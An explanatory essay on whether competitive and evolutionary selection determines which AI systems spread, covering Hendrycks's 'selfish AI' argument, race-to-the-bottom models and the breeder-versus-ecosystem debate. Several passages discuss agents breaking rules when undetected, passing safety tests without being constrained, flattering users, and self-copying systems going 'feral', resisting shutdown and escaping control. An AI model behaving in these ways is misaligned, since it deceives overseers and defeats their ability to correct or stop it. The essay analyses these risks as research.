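# Whether performance in competitive settings determines which AI systems spread

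## What it means for an AI system to spread by winning

AI agents, programs that act on their own toward a goal, already trade assets worth millions of dollars and recommend actions to commanders in battle (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, 2025). Agents that do well in such settings may gain buyers, copies and imitators, while those that do badly may drop out of use. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) simulated this process in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Twenty language-model agents earned money by answering arithmetic problems, and whenever one went bankrupt, an altered copy of one of the most profitable agents replaced it. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds when wrong answers cost money. In a version that charged for long answers instead, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although no agent knew the payment rule and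 nobody had asked for wrong answers.

A *contest* is a setting, such as a market, a cyber conflict or a battle, in which a system's result depends on how it does against rivals. *Spread* is growth in a system's share of use, whether people buy it, copy it, imitate it or build on it. *Selection* is change in a population of systems because some variants spread faster than others. A variant's *fitness* is the rate at which it spreads.

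The definition of spread should include imitation because a design can spread further by being copied than by being sold. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the example of web browsers. Google's Chrome thrived while Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft then moved to a new browser, Edge, which shares Chrome's underlying technology. Everyone who uses Edge adds to the spread of that technology, even if they never use Chrome.

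Fitness in this sense does not measure quality. Being useful helps a product spread, but Hendrycks points out that merely seeming useful also helps, as does being hard to remove. A firm will keep an agent that is built into its daily operations longer than one it can easily switch off, regardless of which does better work.

In *The Nature of Selection* (Price, 1995), written around 1971 and published after his death, the geneticist George Price defined selection to cover cases with or without a chooser. For example, a row of flasks might hold solutions of different strengths, each flask with an empty beaker beside it. If more liquid goes into the beakers from the strong solutions than from the weak ones, the average strength is higher in the beakers than it was in the flasks. This is selection, whatever made the liquid flow that way. The rise and fall of firms and products also counts, but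 a random draw does not. The definition therefore applies whether people control which AI systems get copied (the breeder scenario) or nobody does (the ecosystem scenario).

### Training, choosing and self-copying

Three easily confused processes can change which AI behaviour is common. First, training changes a single model. The standard method, gradient descent, adjusts the model's internal numbers in small steps so that it makes fewer errors. Hammond and colleagues compare this to the development of a single organism. Second, developers, buyers and regulators determine which finished models stay in use, are copied or are banned, which is closer to what decides whether an organism survives and reproduces. Third, a system might copy itself onto other computers, an ability Hendrycks lists among the traits that could give some agents an advantage.

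Humans and AI systems can both influence which systems spread. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a world in which AI systems write their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each line of descent receives. That allotment is the line's fitness. Humans cannot control what an AI proposes as its successor, but they can decline to run it.

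When a trading agent learns a profitable trick in training, the population of trading agents hardly changes. The trick spreads once other firms buy the agent or work out the trick themselves. Hammond and colleagues use "selection" more broadly, calling gradient descent the most salient selection pressure on today's AI. Under the definition above, training is part of selection only where developers train several variants and keep the ones that do best.

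### Competing is not yet being selected

Hammond and colleagues define selection pressures as forces that shape how systems evolve. In a footnote, they distinguish these from competitive pressures, which can exist even where adaptation is impossible. Suppose ten banks license the same trading model on long contracts. The banks compete hard and some lose money, but the model's share of use stays at 100% whichever bank wins, so the competition doesn't select between models.

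Selection can also happen without competition. In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) pointed out that two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. An AI model could likewise spread faster than the rest because it is free to download, without beating any of them. The market that Pilgrim and colleagues built has both kinds of selection. Whether an agent goes bankrupt doesn't depend on what the others earn, but only the five most profitable agents can become parents.

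A contest between AI systems can leave how widely each is used unchanged, and usage can also change without any contest. The claim that systems spread *by winning* therefore needs evidence linking contest results to spread, which neither fierce competition nor rapid spread provides alone.

### Three conditions for selection

Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, which Hendrycks restates for AI as variation, retention and differential fitness. All three are visible on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models there in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*.

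Variation means that individuals differ. For example, IBM's Granite 3.1 language model had 146 derivatives on the site. Some were fine-tuned (trained further on new data), and others were compressed to run on cheaper hardware.

Retention means that later versions resemble earlier ones. Laufer and colleagues compared models' metadata, such as labels for task, language and licence, and found that models in the same family resemble each other more than randomly paired models do. Hendrycks argues that even a model trained from scratch inherits a good deal from earlier models, because its developers reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before.

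Differential fitness means that variants spread at different rates. For example, the original Granite model had eighteen direct offspring. Sixteen had no offspring of their own, and one of the remaining two had far more than the other.

This is good evidence that the conditions hold in open AI development, but weak evidence about anything further. Labels are a poor proxy for behaviour, the number of derivatives doesn't measure the number of users, and no Granite model had to beat a rival to leave descendants. Lewontin's second condition also requires more than resemblance, because fitness itself has to be heritable, so that the offspring of successful parents tend to be successful too. A fine-tuned model can keep its parent's architecture but lose whatever made the parent popular, in which case the parent's success doesn't make the next generation more successful.

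One also has to decide what counts as an individual. In the simulated market, it was the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any task. All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In eight of the ten runs where long answers cost money, every prompt left at the end descended from a single founder, while the underlying model's share did not change. Selection at one level can also oppose selection at another. Lewontin describes a mutant particle in the mould *Aspergillus* that crowds out its normal counterpart inside the cell, but kills any mould that carries only the mutant. A trading strategy could similarly take over inside a firm and then ruin it.

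### How fast a small advantage adds up

If copies are faithful and no new variants turn up, one rule gives the next round's shares. Biologists call it the replicator rule, and in the form that Harris uses it reads:

new share = old share × fitness ÷ average fitness

or, in symbols, x′ = x · f / f̄.

If a variant with 1% of all use spreads 5% faster per round than everything else, its fitness is 1.05, the fitness of the rest is 1, and the average is 0.01 × 1.05 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.0005. After one round its share is 0.01 × 1.05 / 1.0005, or about 1.05%, an increase too small to notice. But each round multiplies the ratio of the variant's share to the rest by 1.05. That ratio starts at 1 to 99 and reaches 1 to 1 when the variant has half of all use, which takes ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 rounds. With a 20% advantage it takes ln 99 / ln 1.2, or about 25 rounds, and with a 1% advantage it takes about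 460.

The variant takes more than half of those 94 rounds to reach an eighth of the market. Its growth then speeds up, and slows again as fewer rivals remain to be replaced, which produces an S-shaped curve. Laufer and colleagues found S-shaped growth in the ten largest model families on Hugging Face. This fits the rule but is a weak test of it, because a fashion that spreads by word of mouth until everyone has heard of it follows the same curve.

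How long this takes in years depends on what a round is. If firms reconsider their software every month, 94 rounds take nearly eight years and 25 take about two. If an army buys once a year, a 5% advantage takes most of a century. Better rivals will usually arrive well before that, and the rule does not account for them. Fitness is also unlikely to stay constant. Hammond and colleagues point to frequency-dependent selection, in which the success of a behaviour depends on how common it already is. Most importantly, the 5% is an advantage in spreading. A system that wins 5% more of its contests may spread 5% faster, much faster, or no faster.

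### Spread and redesign

Copies of AI systems are often not faithful. People fine-tune them, rewrite their instructions and fix their faults, and the changes can be large. The Price equation, also George Price's work, covers both sources of change. In words:

change in the average trait = change through differential spread + change made while copying

In the symbols of Gardner (2020), whose *Price's equation made clear* is a short guide to it:

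Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the amount of some trait that a variant has, and w is its relative fitness, meaning its new share divided by its old one. Δz is the difference in that trait between a variant and its copies, and E is an average over the population. The first term is a covariance, which is positive when variants with more of the trait spread faster. The second term covers all changes between original and copy, from random error to deliberate redesign.

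Suppose two trading agents each account for half of all use. The cautious one stakes 10% of its capital on a single trade and the bold one 20%, so the average stake is 15%. The bold agent does better, with a relative fitness of 1.1 against 0.9 for the cautious one. After a round their shares are 55% and 45%, and differential spread has raised the average stake by half a percentage point. Suppose also that the developers, alarmed by the risk, lower the stake by one percentage point in every copy they ship. The second term is then −1 and the average stake ends at 14.5%, so the population has become more cautious even though the bold agent won and spread.

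Pilgrim and colleagues ran a version of their market that comes close to isolating the second term. Each round, they removed two agents at random and copied randomly chosen survivors, so prompts still varied and passed from parent to copy, but success made no difference. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, the rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting a prompt may by itself tend to make an agent more careful. If so, rewriting accounted for some of the climb to 94% in the accuracy market, and the fall to 10% happened despite it.

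Outside the laboratory, the second term looks large. Laufer and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent share, on average, more traits with each other than with the parent, which would be odd if changes were random. People who adapt models tend to make the same changes. They narrow the models to English, shorten the documentation and move to more permissive licences, sometimes departing from the original developer's terms. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) treats the inheritance of acquired improvements as a separate mechanism and examines how it changes the speed of adaptation under natural selection.

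Redesign also removes the guarantee that average fitness never falls. If copies are exact, average fitness rises each round by the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness, and variance is never negative. This is a version of the biologist R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Harris shows that it easily fails for AI systems that design their successors. If each system in a single line of descent can produce only one possible successor, selection has no alternatives to act on, and fitness can drop at every step. To show that fitness still climbs to the highest reachable level, Harris has to assume that fitness has a ceiling and that every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a locked copy of itself.

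The equation predicts nothing on its own because, as Gardner makes clear, it follows from the definitions of its terms. He recounts that critics have compared it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals. It is still useful for sorting evidence. An army's drones might become more autonomous because units drop the losing models and order more of the winning ones, which is differential spread. The same change could happen because manufacturers rewrite the software on every model, which is redesign. Whether battlefield results prompted the rewrite is then a separate question.

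### Four questions

Whether contests determine which AI systems spread is really four questions, and the answers need not agree.

Winning helps an AI system spread only to the extent that its competitive results affect its fitness. Price, timing and access to customers also affect fitness and may matter more, so a system can win often and still be rare.

Strong sales don't usually show that an AI system has spread beyond what its designers intended, because designers usually hope for them. Hendrycks expects competition to take away designers' control over which systems spread, while others respond that people still decide what gets copied. The licence changes on Hugging Face are a mild example of copies departing from their original terms, though people made every change.

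Competition can spread unwanted traits along with the ones that win. Price gives the example of a prospector who picks out rocks by the colour of the gold in them and, where gold and silver occur together, collects silver without noticing it. A trait that changes because it is tied to another trait under selection is called a correlated trait. Accuracy was a correlated trait in the market that charged for long answers, since the agents that wrote less also got more sums wrong.

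Rules can in principle affect the outcome through either half of the Price equation, by altering what is rewarded or by limiting what people may copy and how they may change it. In the simulated market, a different payment rule was enough to make similar starting populations move in opposite directions. But the experimenters wrote that rule themselves, and none of the twenty agents could get around it.

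## The view that competition selects AI systems against their designers' wishes

On this view, the wishes of AI developers have little long-run effect on which systems spread. If a less careful rival's system does better, buyers will choose it and other developers will copy it.

The idea that competition can select winners regardless of intentions is older than AI. The economist Armen Alchian applied it to firms in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He objected to economists' usual assumption that firms maximise profit, because nobody can know which action will do so in an uncertain world. He added that many predictions don't depend on this assumption, since firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever they were trying to do.

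Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. They were lucky, though an observer might credit them with foresight. If the petrol then moves to another road, some of the stranded travellers set off again and the traffic pattern changes, although nobody has changed route. Anyone who knows where the petrol is can predict the traffic without knowing what the travellers were thinking.

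Asking people about their intentions can therefore be a poor way to predict what will happen. Suppose wages rise and every employer truthfully says they won't adjust their workforce. Firms that already use less labour now have lower costs than their competitors, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up with fewer workers relative to its capital. Similarly, every AI developer could truthfully deny ever having weakened a safeguard, and the average AI system in use could still become less safe because developers with weak safeguards grew faster.

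Alchian thought that people act with purpose. Firms copy whatever seems to have worked for others, and because they copy imperfectly, they sometimes innovate by accident. Alchian compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection.

Two of Alchian's own points limit how much the argument can prove about AI. First, long success can be luck. If two million Parisians paired off to toss coins, each pair playing until the winner of the first toss lost the lead, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years of eight-hour days. A trading agent with the best record out of thousands may likewise have been lucky, and firms that copy it may gain nothing. Second, competition can only select from what somebody has tried. Developers therefore keep some influence, since a system can't spread unless one of them builds it, but the more developers there are,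 the more likely it is that one will.

### From firms to AI systems

Hendrycks's argument about AI begins with delegation. Companies give tasks to AI systems because they are cheaper and more efficient than people. At first, staff check the results carefully. After months or years without corrections, companies drop the checks to save money. Instructions also become vaguer. A firm whose agent has spent a year producing good advertisements from detailed briefs may simply ask it for a new campaign based on what worked before. Eventually agents may get access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to delegate lose ground to competitors that delegate.

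The next premise is that companies and governments adopt the most effective agents available to beat their rivals. Organizations with worse designs then copy better ones, much as states copy each other's weapons for fear of falling behind. The last premise is that constraints that reduce performance tend to disappear. For example, one user may tell an agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous user tells it not to get caught.

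Hendrycks concludes that the most widespread agents will tend to be "selfish", meaning they behave in ways that help them spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. If AI systems also take over the design of their successors, people will have even less influence over later generations.

As evidence that this has already begun, Hendrycks compares two game-playing programs. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program that learned by playing against itself, could easily have beaten Deep Blue, but its reasoning is much harder to follow. Developers gave up transparency, which helps with safety, because the opaque method worked better. However, Deep Blue's transparency was a by-product of how it worked and never restricted what it could do, so the example doesn't show that developers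 remove restrictions in order to win.

People still choose which AI systems to keep, as breeders do with dogs, but Hendrycks argues that they often choose under duress. A company that would prefer to sell a slower, safer agent may sell the faster one because its rivals will. That is plausible, but Hendrycks also suggests that choosing an AI system because it is more competitive can itself count as natural selection. Nearly all commercial AI development already fits that definition, and no evidence of people choosing could count against the view. A more useful test is whether developers would choose differently if their rivals had to do the same. Competition is overriding their wishes if they would, but not if they would still choose the same system.

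### Why weaker constraints might win

A constraint removes options. If A is the set of all actions open to an agent and C is the smaller set that its constraints allow, then

best payoff in A ≥ best payoff in C

because everything in C is also in A. Most of the time the best action is lawful and the two agents do equally well. Occasionally the best action is forbidden, and only the less constrained agent can take it. Hendrycks points out that such an agent need not break the law often to come out ahead.

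For example, suppose an illegal trade would earn $10,000, with a 5% chance of detection and a fine of $100,000. The expected fine is $5,000, so an agent that weighs fines against profits makes the trade and expects to gain $5,000. If the fine is $300,000, the expected fine is $15,000, so the agent declines the trade and earns the same as an agent that never breaks the law.

The larger fine removes the advantage of weak constraints, but it doesn't remove the agents that have them. Those agents remain in use and could still make a trade that is harder to detect. Hendrycks similarly argues that societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations without eliminating them, partly because some people behave well only when they might get caught.

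The inequality is a matter of logic, but it has three conditions when applied to real agents:

- The agent has to choose well. One that underestimates the chance of detection will lose money on trades that a constrained agent would never have considered.
- Other people have to treat both agents alike. A client may refuse to give account access to an agent that might steal, in which case the constraint creates options as well as removing them.
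- Higher payoffs have to lead to faster spread, which is a separate question.

Only experiments and experience can settle how often forbidden actions give an agent an advantage, and whether selection for winning makes agents more willing to take them.

### Why one careful developer can't stop it

Suppose a developer with 20% of the market keeps a safeguard that makes its systems spread 5% more slowly per round than its competitors' systems. Under the replicator rule, its share falls to about 11% after 14 rounds and about 2% after 45. Its restraint has not changed what other developers sell, and most systems in use lack the safeguard.

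Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given this as a reason for changing its own policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that it dropped this pledge in a new version of the policy, released in February 2026. In the new version, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

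This is close to what Hendrycks predicted, because a developer that had wanted a constraint gave it up and cited its rivals. The evidence is limited, since companies have an interest in blaming competitors for unpopular decisions. The pledge also restricted the company rather than the behaviour of its models, so dropping it does not show that less constrained models outcompete others.

Buyers can also penalise developers for restricting how their models are used. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, which the company restricts. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. A judge in Northern California found this to be "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. In September, however, a federal appeals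 court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The dispute suggests that a developer can lose a very large customer over constraints. But the Pentagon did not exclude the models for performing worse than a rival's, so the dispute is not evidence that contests determine which AI systems spread.

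### A race between teams

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman used game theory to work out how far teams would cut safety precautions in a race to build the first very powerful AI. In their model, each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

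Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number µ represents how much skill matters. Giving up all safety adds only 1 to a team's score, so if capabilities range from 0 to 10, reducing safety will rarely change who wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes µ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

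Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its safety level while the others keep theirs. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is ε × s × e/µ. The cost is a higher chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Those have probability 1/n, so the cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

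s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least as large as en.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. At that level, lowering safety by 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by 0.01. Since winning is worth 0.5, the gain is 0.005. Lowering safety also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases the team would have won anyway, so the loss is 0.01 × 0.5, which is also 0.005.

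If three more teams join, each has only a 20% chance of winning. With the same cut, a team now loses 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 but still gains 0.005, so every team keeps cutting until its safety level reaches 0.2, where the risk of disaster is 80%. Extra rivals make the race more dangerous because a team's shortcuts can cause a disaster only if it wins, and each team wins less often.

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these risks for other cases:

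| Case | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability (µ = 1, e = 1) | 50% | 80% |
| Same, but skill matters twice as much (µ = 2) | 0% | 60% |
| Same as the first, but with half the enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own capability (µ = 1, e = 1) | 67% | 83% |
| Every team knows every capability (µ = 1, e = 1) | 67% | 83% |

Knowledge makes things worse because a team that knows it is weak also knows that it can probably win only by taking risks. When everyone's capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by e, so a leader with a close rival takes few precautions.

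A more recent model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), complicates this result. In it, two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Racing can continue indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. The difference may be that in a single race, teams that don't know their rivals' capabilities can't react to a close rival, whereas over many rounds each firm needs to see that the other is holding back.

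The race model explains why teams might cut back on safety even if they all prefer it. But in the model, no one copies the winner and there is no second generation, so it models competitive pressure rather than selection. It also assumes that safety slows development, which is one of the things Hendrycks's argument needs to establish.

### Do people behave this way?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a simple race in pairs. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

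The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that players' attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players often chose the unsafe option even when the maximum risk was 90%.

The 338 players were also more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and this held up across several analyses. They seemed to play more safely when ahead and less safely when behind, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. These findings fit the idea that one developer's shortcuts encourage another's. They are exploratory, though, and players in a short game have no customers, regulators or reputation to worry about.

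Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of the game, in which strategies that earn more become more common. With strong selection, players who are always unsafe do best when the maximum risk is low. When it is 90%, the most successful strategy is to start safely and then respond to what the opponent does. Competition is equally strong in both cases, so whether it favours caution depends on how much of the risk falls on the person taking it.

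### When constraints help a system spread

Hendrycks accepts that some economic incentives favor safety, but believes that the demand for performance outweighs them. That may not be true in every market. Hendrycks's own examples of evolution outside biology include car designs, and he notes that reliable cars sell better and that regulations can affect which designs succeed.

The same could apply to AI agents. A bank that uses the trading agent from the earlier example has to pay any fines the agent incurs. If the bank can't tell how well the agent judges the chance of detection, it may prefer one that never makes illegal trades. The constrained agent would then earn slightly less per trade but spread faster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes this possibility in a model where unsafe developers may be found out, after which nobody adopts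 their products and they earn nothing. The paper assumes this penalty rather than establishing it, but the model shows how much depends on the chance of exposure.

Liability can also come too late to prevent harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how Ford, under pressure from foreign carmakers, set out to develop the Pinto in only 25 months. The car's petrol tank was near the rear bumper and could explode in a collision. Ford's president at the time liked to say that "Safety doesn't sell". A jury eventually held the company liable, but only after people had died.

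Hendrycks and colleagues also cite two crashes of a Boeing airliner and the gas leak at Bhopal in India. Such cases show that competition can erode safety, but not how often it does, because a list of disasters leaves out the products that competition made safer.

Buyers may also be unable to tell which systems are safe. Hendrycks argues that training rewards an AI system for answers that people believe are right, which can teach it to tell users what they want to hear and so seem more useful than it is.

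Appearing safe can help a system spread, just as appearing useful can. When US regulators required cars to pass emissions tests, Volkswagen installed software that changed how the engine ran during a test. The cars passed but polluted more in normal use. If customers want constrained agents but can check them only with tests, agents that pass the tests without being constrained may spread as well as agents that are constrained.

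This weakens the hope that customers will reward safety. It also weakens the claim that systems spread by winning, because a system that looks good enough can spread without winning. Appearances should matter less where results are public and hard to fake, as with a trading loss or a destroyed vehicle. Even then, a system with a short record can look good because it was lucky.

### What would count against the view

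Hendrycks argues that selection is certain once Lewontin's three conditions hold, which leaves only its strength in doubt. Strength depends on how quickly AI systems adapt, how many different ones there are and how intensely their users compete. The certainty comes from the definitions, so it tells us nothing about whether constraints will disappear. That depends on premises that evidence could contradict:

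| Premise | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Competing firms delegate more to AI and check it less | Firms in fierce competition keep human approval for years without losing customers |
| They adopt the most effective agents | Price or existing contracts predict which agents firms use better than contest results do |
| Losers copy winners | Rival designs stay different long after one has clearly won |
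| Constraints cost performance | The same agent does equally well with and without a constraint, after counting fines and lost clients |
| Developers drop constraints because of their rivals | They drop them just as readily when a rule binds every rival |

The view could be right even if some of its premises don't hold everywhere. Firms might keep human approval for large payments, for example, while competition still favoured less constrained agents for everything else. The view depends more on the premise that constraints reduce performance. If a constraint doesn't reduce performance, competition gives nobody a reason to drop it, however intense it is. This premise is also one of the easier ones to test, because researchers can enter the same model in the same contest with different instructions.

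It is much harder to find out whether developers are acting against their own wishes, since their public explanations may be self-serving. One test would be whether they support a law requiring every leading developer to pause under the same conditions. If rivals are what keep Anthropic from pausing, the company should support such a law even when it would delay one of its own models.

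## The view that people still choose which AI systems spread

In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for selection, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs differ in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and people often kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least stop it from breeding. As a result, many breeds have become meek and obedient, which is nearly the opposite of the selfishness that Hendrycks expects from AI.

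Boudry and Friederich think that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of "natural selection". Hendrycks shows that AI meets a minimal definition, which also covers breeding, but then predicts selfish systems because selfishness is common in wild animals, which nobody bred. In an appendix, Hendrycks mentions the distinction between natural and artificial selection but sets it aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether selection happens, but argue that it determines which traits spread.

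### More and less Darwinian processes

They use a scale from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith to judge how closely AI development resembles evolution in the wild. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), he defines a Darwinian population as any collection of things that can evolve by natural selection, then separates clear cases from marginal ones. Populations can differ in several ways at once, such as how accurately their members copy themselves and how smoothly fitness changes with changes in a trait. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they multiply at different rates but don't mutate.

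AI development differs from the clear cases in at least three ways:

| | Clear Darwinian case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Small, random changes | Often deliberate changes, including complete redesigns |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including rival companies |
| What decides which variants multiply | How well they survive and reproduce unaided | Choices by developers, buyers and regulators |

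Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important. In the wild, a trait that helps an animal reproduce now will spread even if it causes trouble later. A breeder can foresee the trouble and reject the trait. A dog that bites may be stronger and more fertile than its littermates and still leave no puppies, because breeders reject it. What breeders want is therefore a much better guide to which dogs will become common than what helps an animal survive unaided.

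People choose with varying degrees of foresight, though. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works toward a chosen trait, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and the breed changes without a plan. A bank that renews its contract for whichever trading agent earned the most is doing something closer to unconscious selection. It decides which agent stays in use, but it may never have considered most of that agent's traits.

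### Who controls the copying

Biologists usually decide whether an animal is domesticated by asking who controls its reproduction. House cats are at best partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that today's AI systems are fully domesticated by this standard. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making altered copies of itself and competing with other language models. Even when developers use an evolutionary search to improve a system, they decide when to run the search and what to do with the results.

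People can control which AI systems are copied without making those systems safe. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army that keeps only its most lethal AI systems is domesticating them in the same technical sense. On this view, AI systems will have the traits their selectors want, which in war may include aggression.

Boudry and Friederich also consider AI systems that design their own successors. They see no reason to expect blind selection there either, since an advanced AI could plan its own evolution at least as deliberately as people do. This may be a reason to doubt that such systems would become selfish the way animals did, but it does not support the claim that people still choose which systems spread, because the AI systems would be doing the planning.

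Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's warning in one case, where AI systems copy themselves without supervision, vary, and compete for computing time and money over many generations. They would expect such systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off. They call this "going feral", the term biologists use when domestic animals return to living without human control. They think it could happen through human error or because somebody intended it.

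Domestic species have gone feral many times, though *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of the biology, reports that domestication often leaves animals and plants less able to thrive in nature. An AI agent that needs a company's servers and a paid account might similarly struggle on its own, at least at first.

### Can a competitive market breed for safety?

Companies might still select AI systems for profit alone. Boudry and Friederich respond that competition did not erode safety in aviation or nuclear power. Flying has become much safer although airlines compete hard, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it and an accident can ruin a company's reputation. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes fewer deaths per unit of energy than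 most other sources, even counting its accidents, although critics once predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would make them more dangerous.

These cases show that competition doesn't always make technology more dangerous, but they are weaker evidence about AI. A plane crash is public, investigators can usually find its cause, and the people buying the tickets are the ones at risk. A company's AI agent may harm people who had no part in choosing it, and they may never find out that it harmed them.

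Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two other differences. AI has so many uses that regulators will struggle to list the ways it could fail, and engineers understand how it works far less well than they understand a reactor. They reply that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing about genes. But they also mention that some potato varieties turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again, so breeders' ignorance carried risks.

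### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS. The abstract distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and humans gradually lose control.

One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody sets the programs a goal, yet parasites evolved, followed by parasites of those parasites. Tierra shows that selfish replicators can arise in software, though it runs in a sealed environment and its programs are far simpler than a language model.

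The three agree with Boudry and Friederich that breeding differs from uncontrolled evolution, but they doubt that AI breeders will stay in control. Farmers bred animals for traits such as the taste of their milk or the colour of their fur, which don't help the animals escape. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that selection for intelligence could make AI systems more able to deceive people and escape their control. People can control cattle partly because they are cleverer than cattle, and AI developers are working to close the gap in intelligence between people and AI.

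Müller and his co-authors also object that AI has no single breeder. A developer may select for docility, but platforms may then favour versions that hold users' attention or get past filters, and attackers will favour versions that are good at attacking. They write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology" where anyone can download a model and change it. Boudry quotes this passage in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* to answer it.

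Their last main argument is that imperfect control can be self-defeating. Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Similarly, if people tried to delete self-copying AI systems and missed a few, the survivors would tend to be the hardest to find.

The two sides draw opposite lessons from the way AI developers borrow from each other. Boudry and Friederich argue that borrowing mixes the lines of descent and makes the process less Darwinian. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this borrowing to that of bacteria, which can acquire resistance by copying genes from quite different lineages instead of waiting for the right mutation. An AI system might similarly work out which abilities it needs to survive and find the code for them. A process can therefore be low on Godfrey-Smith's scale and still adapt very quickly. The scale does not measure danger, though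 it helps to judge whether lessons from wild animals apply to AI.

### Boudry's reply

Boudry first responded in May with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) in Quillette. In July, PNAS published his commentary, a condensed version of the *Brooms* essay, along with a short reply from the three authors.

On intelligence, Boudry points to chess programs, which programmers have selected for playing strength for decades. The programs now easily beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control than before. This is good evidence that winning a contest does not by itself produce a wish to dominate. It is weaker evidence about agents that can spend money or run other software, because a chess program can only choose a move.

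Boudry also denies that many selectors amount to an ecosystem. He argues that thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners made their own breeding decisions, often without thinking about it, and nobody calls the result wild. He adds that varied tastes should make AI systems less likely to all turn out the same way. In his view, if attackers breed an AI to attack or platforms breed one to be addictive, the harm comes from human intentions, as it did when tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive.

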